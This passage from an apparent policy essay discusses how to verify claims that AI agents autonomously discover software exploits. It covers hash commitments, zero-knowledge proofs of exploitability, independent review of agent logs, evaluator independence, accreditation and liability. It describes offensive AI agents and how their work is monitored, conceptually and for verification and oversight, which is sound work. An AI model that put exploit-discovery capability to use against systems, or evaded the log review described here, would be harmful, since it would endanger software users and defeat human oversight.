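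A dishonest finder could also publish many fingerprints and reveal only the files that turned out well. Under its rules, Anthropic never removes a fingerprint and marks any it withdraws, which makes this easier to notice. It also lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. Someone judging the whole programme could count the withdrawn entries as well as the successful ones.

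The greatest limitation is that the files don't appear to document how each flaw was found. Anthropic says each file records the affected project, the flaw's location and severity, and the steps to reproduce it. It doesn't list the model's name, the instructions the model received or a record of what it did. An opened file can therefore show that Anthropic knew about a flaw, but not that Mythos Preview found it or that nobody helped. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by adding a fingerprint of the agent's complete record to each file, then showing the record to an independent reviewer. To support a success rate, it would also have to commit to the number of runs before starting them.

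### Zero-knowledge proofs of exploits

If a researcher publishes only a hash of an exploit, others have to wait until the flaw is fixed to check the claim. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing why, so it could in principle confirm that an exploit works while the exploit is still secret.

For a software flaw, the two sides first agree on a public program P, a mathematical description of the processor it runs on, and a forbidden result, such as the program revealing a password. The prover has a secret input x, which is the exploit. The statement to be proved is:

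"I know an x such that P, given x, reaches the forbidden result within T steps."

The prover runs the program on the secret input and records every step. Software then turns this record into a large set of equations that have a solution only if each step follows the processor's rules and the last step produces the forbidden result. The prover then produces a cryptographic proof that it knows a solution. Anyone who checks the proof learns that such an input exists and that the prover has it, but doesn't learn the input itself.

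Researchers have built such proofs for real software, though not yet on the scale that the Mythos claims would need. In *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) produced proofs for a simple chip found in small electronic devices and tested them on hacking puzzles. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) went further in *Cheesecloth*, proving knowledge of two well-known flaws in old versions of widely used programs. One was in FFmpeg, and the other was the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which had exposed passwords and encryption keys on many websites in 2014.

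The main obstacle is size, because the equations have to cover every step the program takes. A modern browser may carry out billions of steps during an attack, and an operating system has many parts running at once. Cuéllar and colleagues saved work by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, but anything revealed also helps an attacker. The mathematical description may also omit protections that the real computer has, so a valid proof could describe an attack that fails in practice.

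The proof also has to name the program. Naming it posed little risk when finding a flaw took an expert several months. Now that anyone can set an AI agent to search a named program, announcing that it contains an exploitable flaw could start a race to find the flaw. A finder should therefore probably show the proof to the software maker or a regulator who doubts the report, not to the public.

A zero-knowledge proof of an exploit does not show who or what discovered it. Cryptographers have made similar proofs that a particular AI model produced a particular output, but *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. An attack agent built on a leading model performs many calculations, each much larger. For some time, an independent party will still have to watch the agent or read its records to confirm that it found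 the exploit.

| Method | Flaw exists | Exploitable | AI did the work | Human help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, after the report is public | if others can reproduce it | if the report includes an exploit | no | no | no |
| Zero-knowledge proof | yes | yes, on the modelled computer | no | no | no |
| Software maker's fix | yes | not always | no | no | no |
| Independent test on a range | only planted flaws | yes, on the range | yes | yes | yes, on the range |
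| Independent review of all records | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes, if failed runs are included |

The easiest good way to certify a claim like Anthropic's is for the software makers to fix the flaws it reports and for an independent reviewer to check the agent's records for a random sample of them. The makers would confirm that the flaws are real, and the reviewer would confirm how the AI found them. Neither would need to publish an exploit, and the reviewer would not need a copy of the model.

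CodeWall could have arranged something similar after it broke into McKinsey. Its agent had a record of every request it sent, and McKinsey's servers should have had a record of every request they received. McKinsey's forensics firm could have compared the two records and confirmed how long the attack took, how much data the agent read and whether a person stepped in. This would have answered most of Kiledjian's doubts without exposing anyone's messages.

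### Checking the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on AI developers for money or access has a reason to please them. This applies to the six firms that review Anthropic's findings and, to a lesser extent, to unpaid groups such as METR, which still need developers to give them access. A developer can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to let the evaluator publish unfavourable results. Developers could reduce it further by paying into a common fund and having an independent body choose the evaluator for each test, because no evaluator could then lose a client by reporting a failure.

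Evaluators must also be able to run an agent safely. The 2026 accidents at AISI and Irregular show that neither official status nor commercial experience is enough to establish that they can.

One proposal is to accredit evaluators, as several countries already do for penetration testers and for laboratories that test product security. Existing schemes mainly check that testers are competent. A scheme for offensive agents would also have to inspect how the evaluator blocks traffic to outsiders, monitors the agent during a run and stores the findings. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection against lawsuits. The protection would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A state that adopted this would need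 to inspect the certifiers' work and remove the careless ones.

Accreditation can also exclude useful critics, just as the British government's planned defence for researchers would have left out most of the profession. Stenberg does not need a licence to say that four of five vulnerabilities reported in curl were not vulnerabilities. Accreditation should therefore be required for handling unreleased agents and unpatched flaws, but not for publishing an opinion about a capability claim.

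Academics have a related problem, because a company can close their accounts if they test its model in ways that break its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies already offer similar protection to people who report vulnerabilities. The promise would let outsiders check claims about public models but would not give them access to restricted ones such as Mythos Preview.

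Compulsory incident reporting would help with claims like the one Anthropic made in November 2025. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. A similar rule could require AI developers to give an official investigator the model's conversations, the indicators of compromise and an explanation of any figure for autonomy. The investigator could then publish a short statement of which parts of the developer's account the evidence supports. Defenders would get the indicators quickly, and the public would have an independent check on the company's claims.

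The remaining proposal is to make companies liable for what they say about their systems. Some law already covers this. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Regulators could treat untested claims about attack agents the same way, and could hold evaluators responsible for certificates they issue without doing the evaluation.

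Liability could discourage honest warnings. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability may not be able to prove it in public without helping attackers, and its lawyers might advise it to say nothing. The law could address this by requiring only that the developer had reasonable evidence when it spoke and had shown it in confidence to a qualified outsider. Anthropic could probably have met this standard in April, at least for the flaws its contractors had reviewed. CodeWall would find it much harder, because it has not published its agent's records or named an independent reviewer who has seen them.
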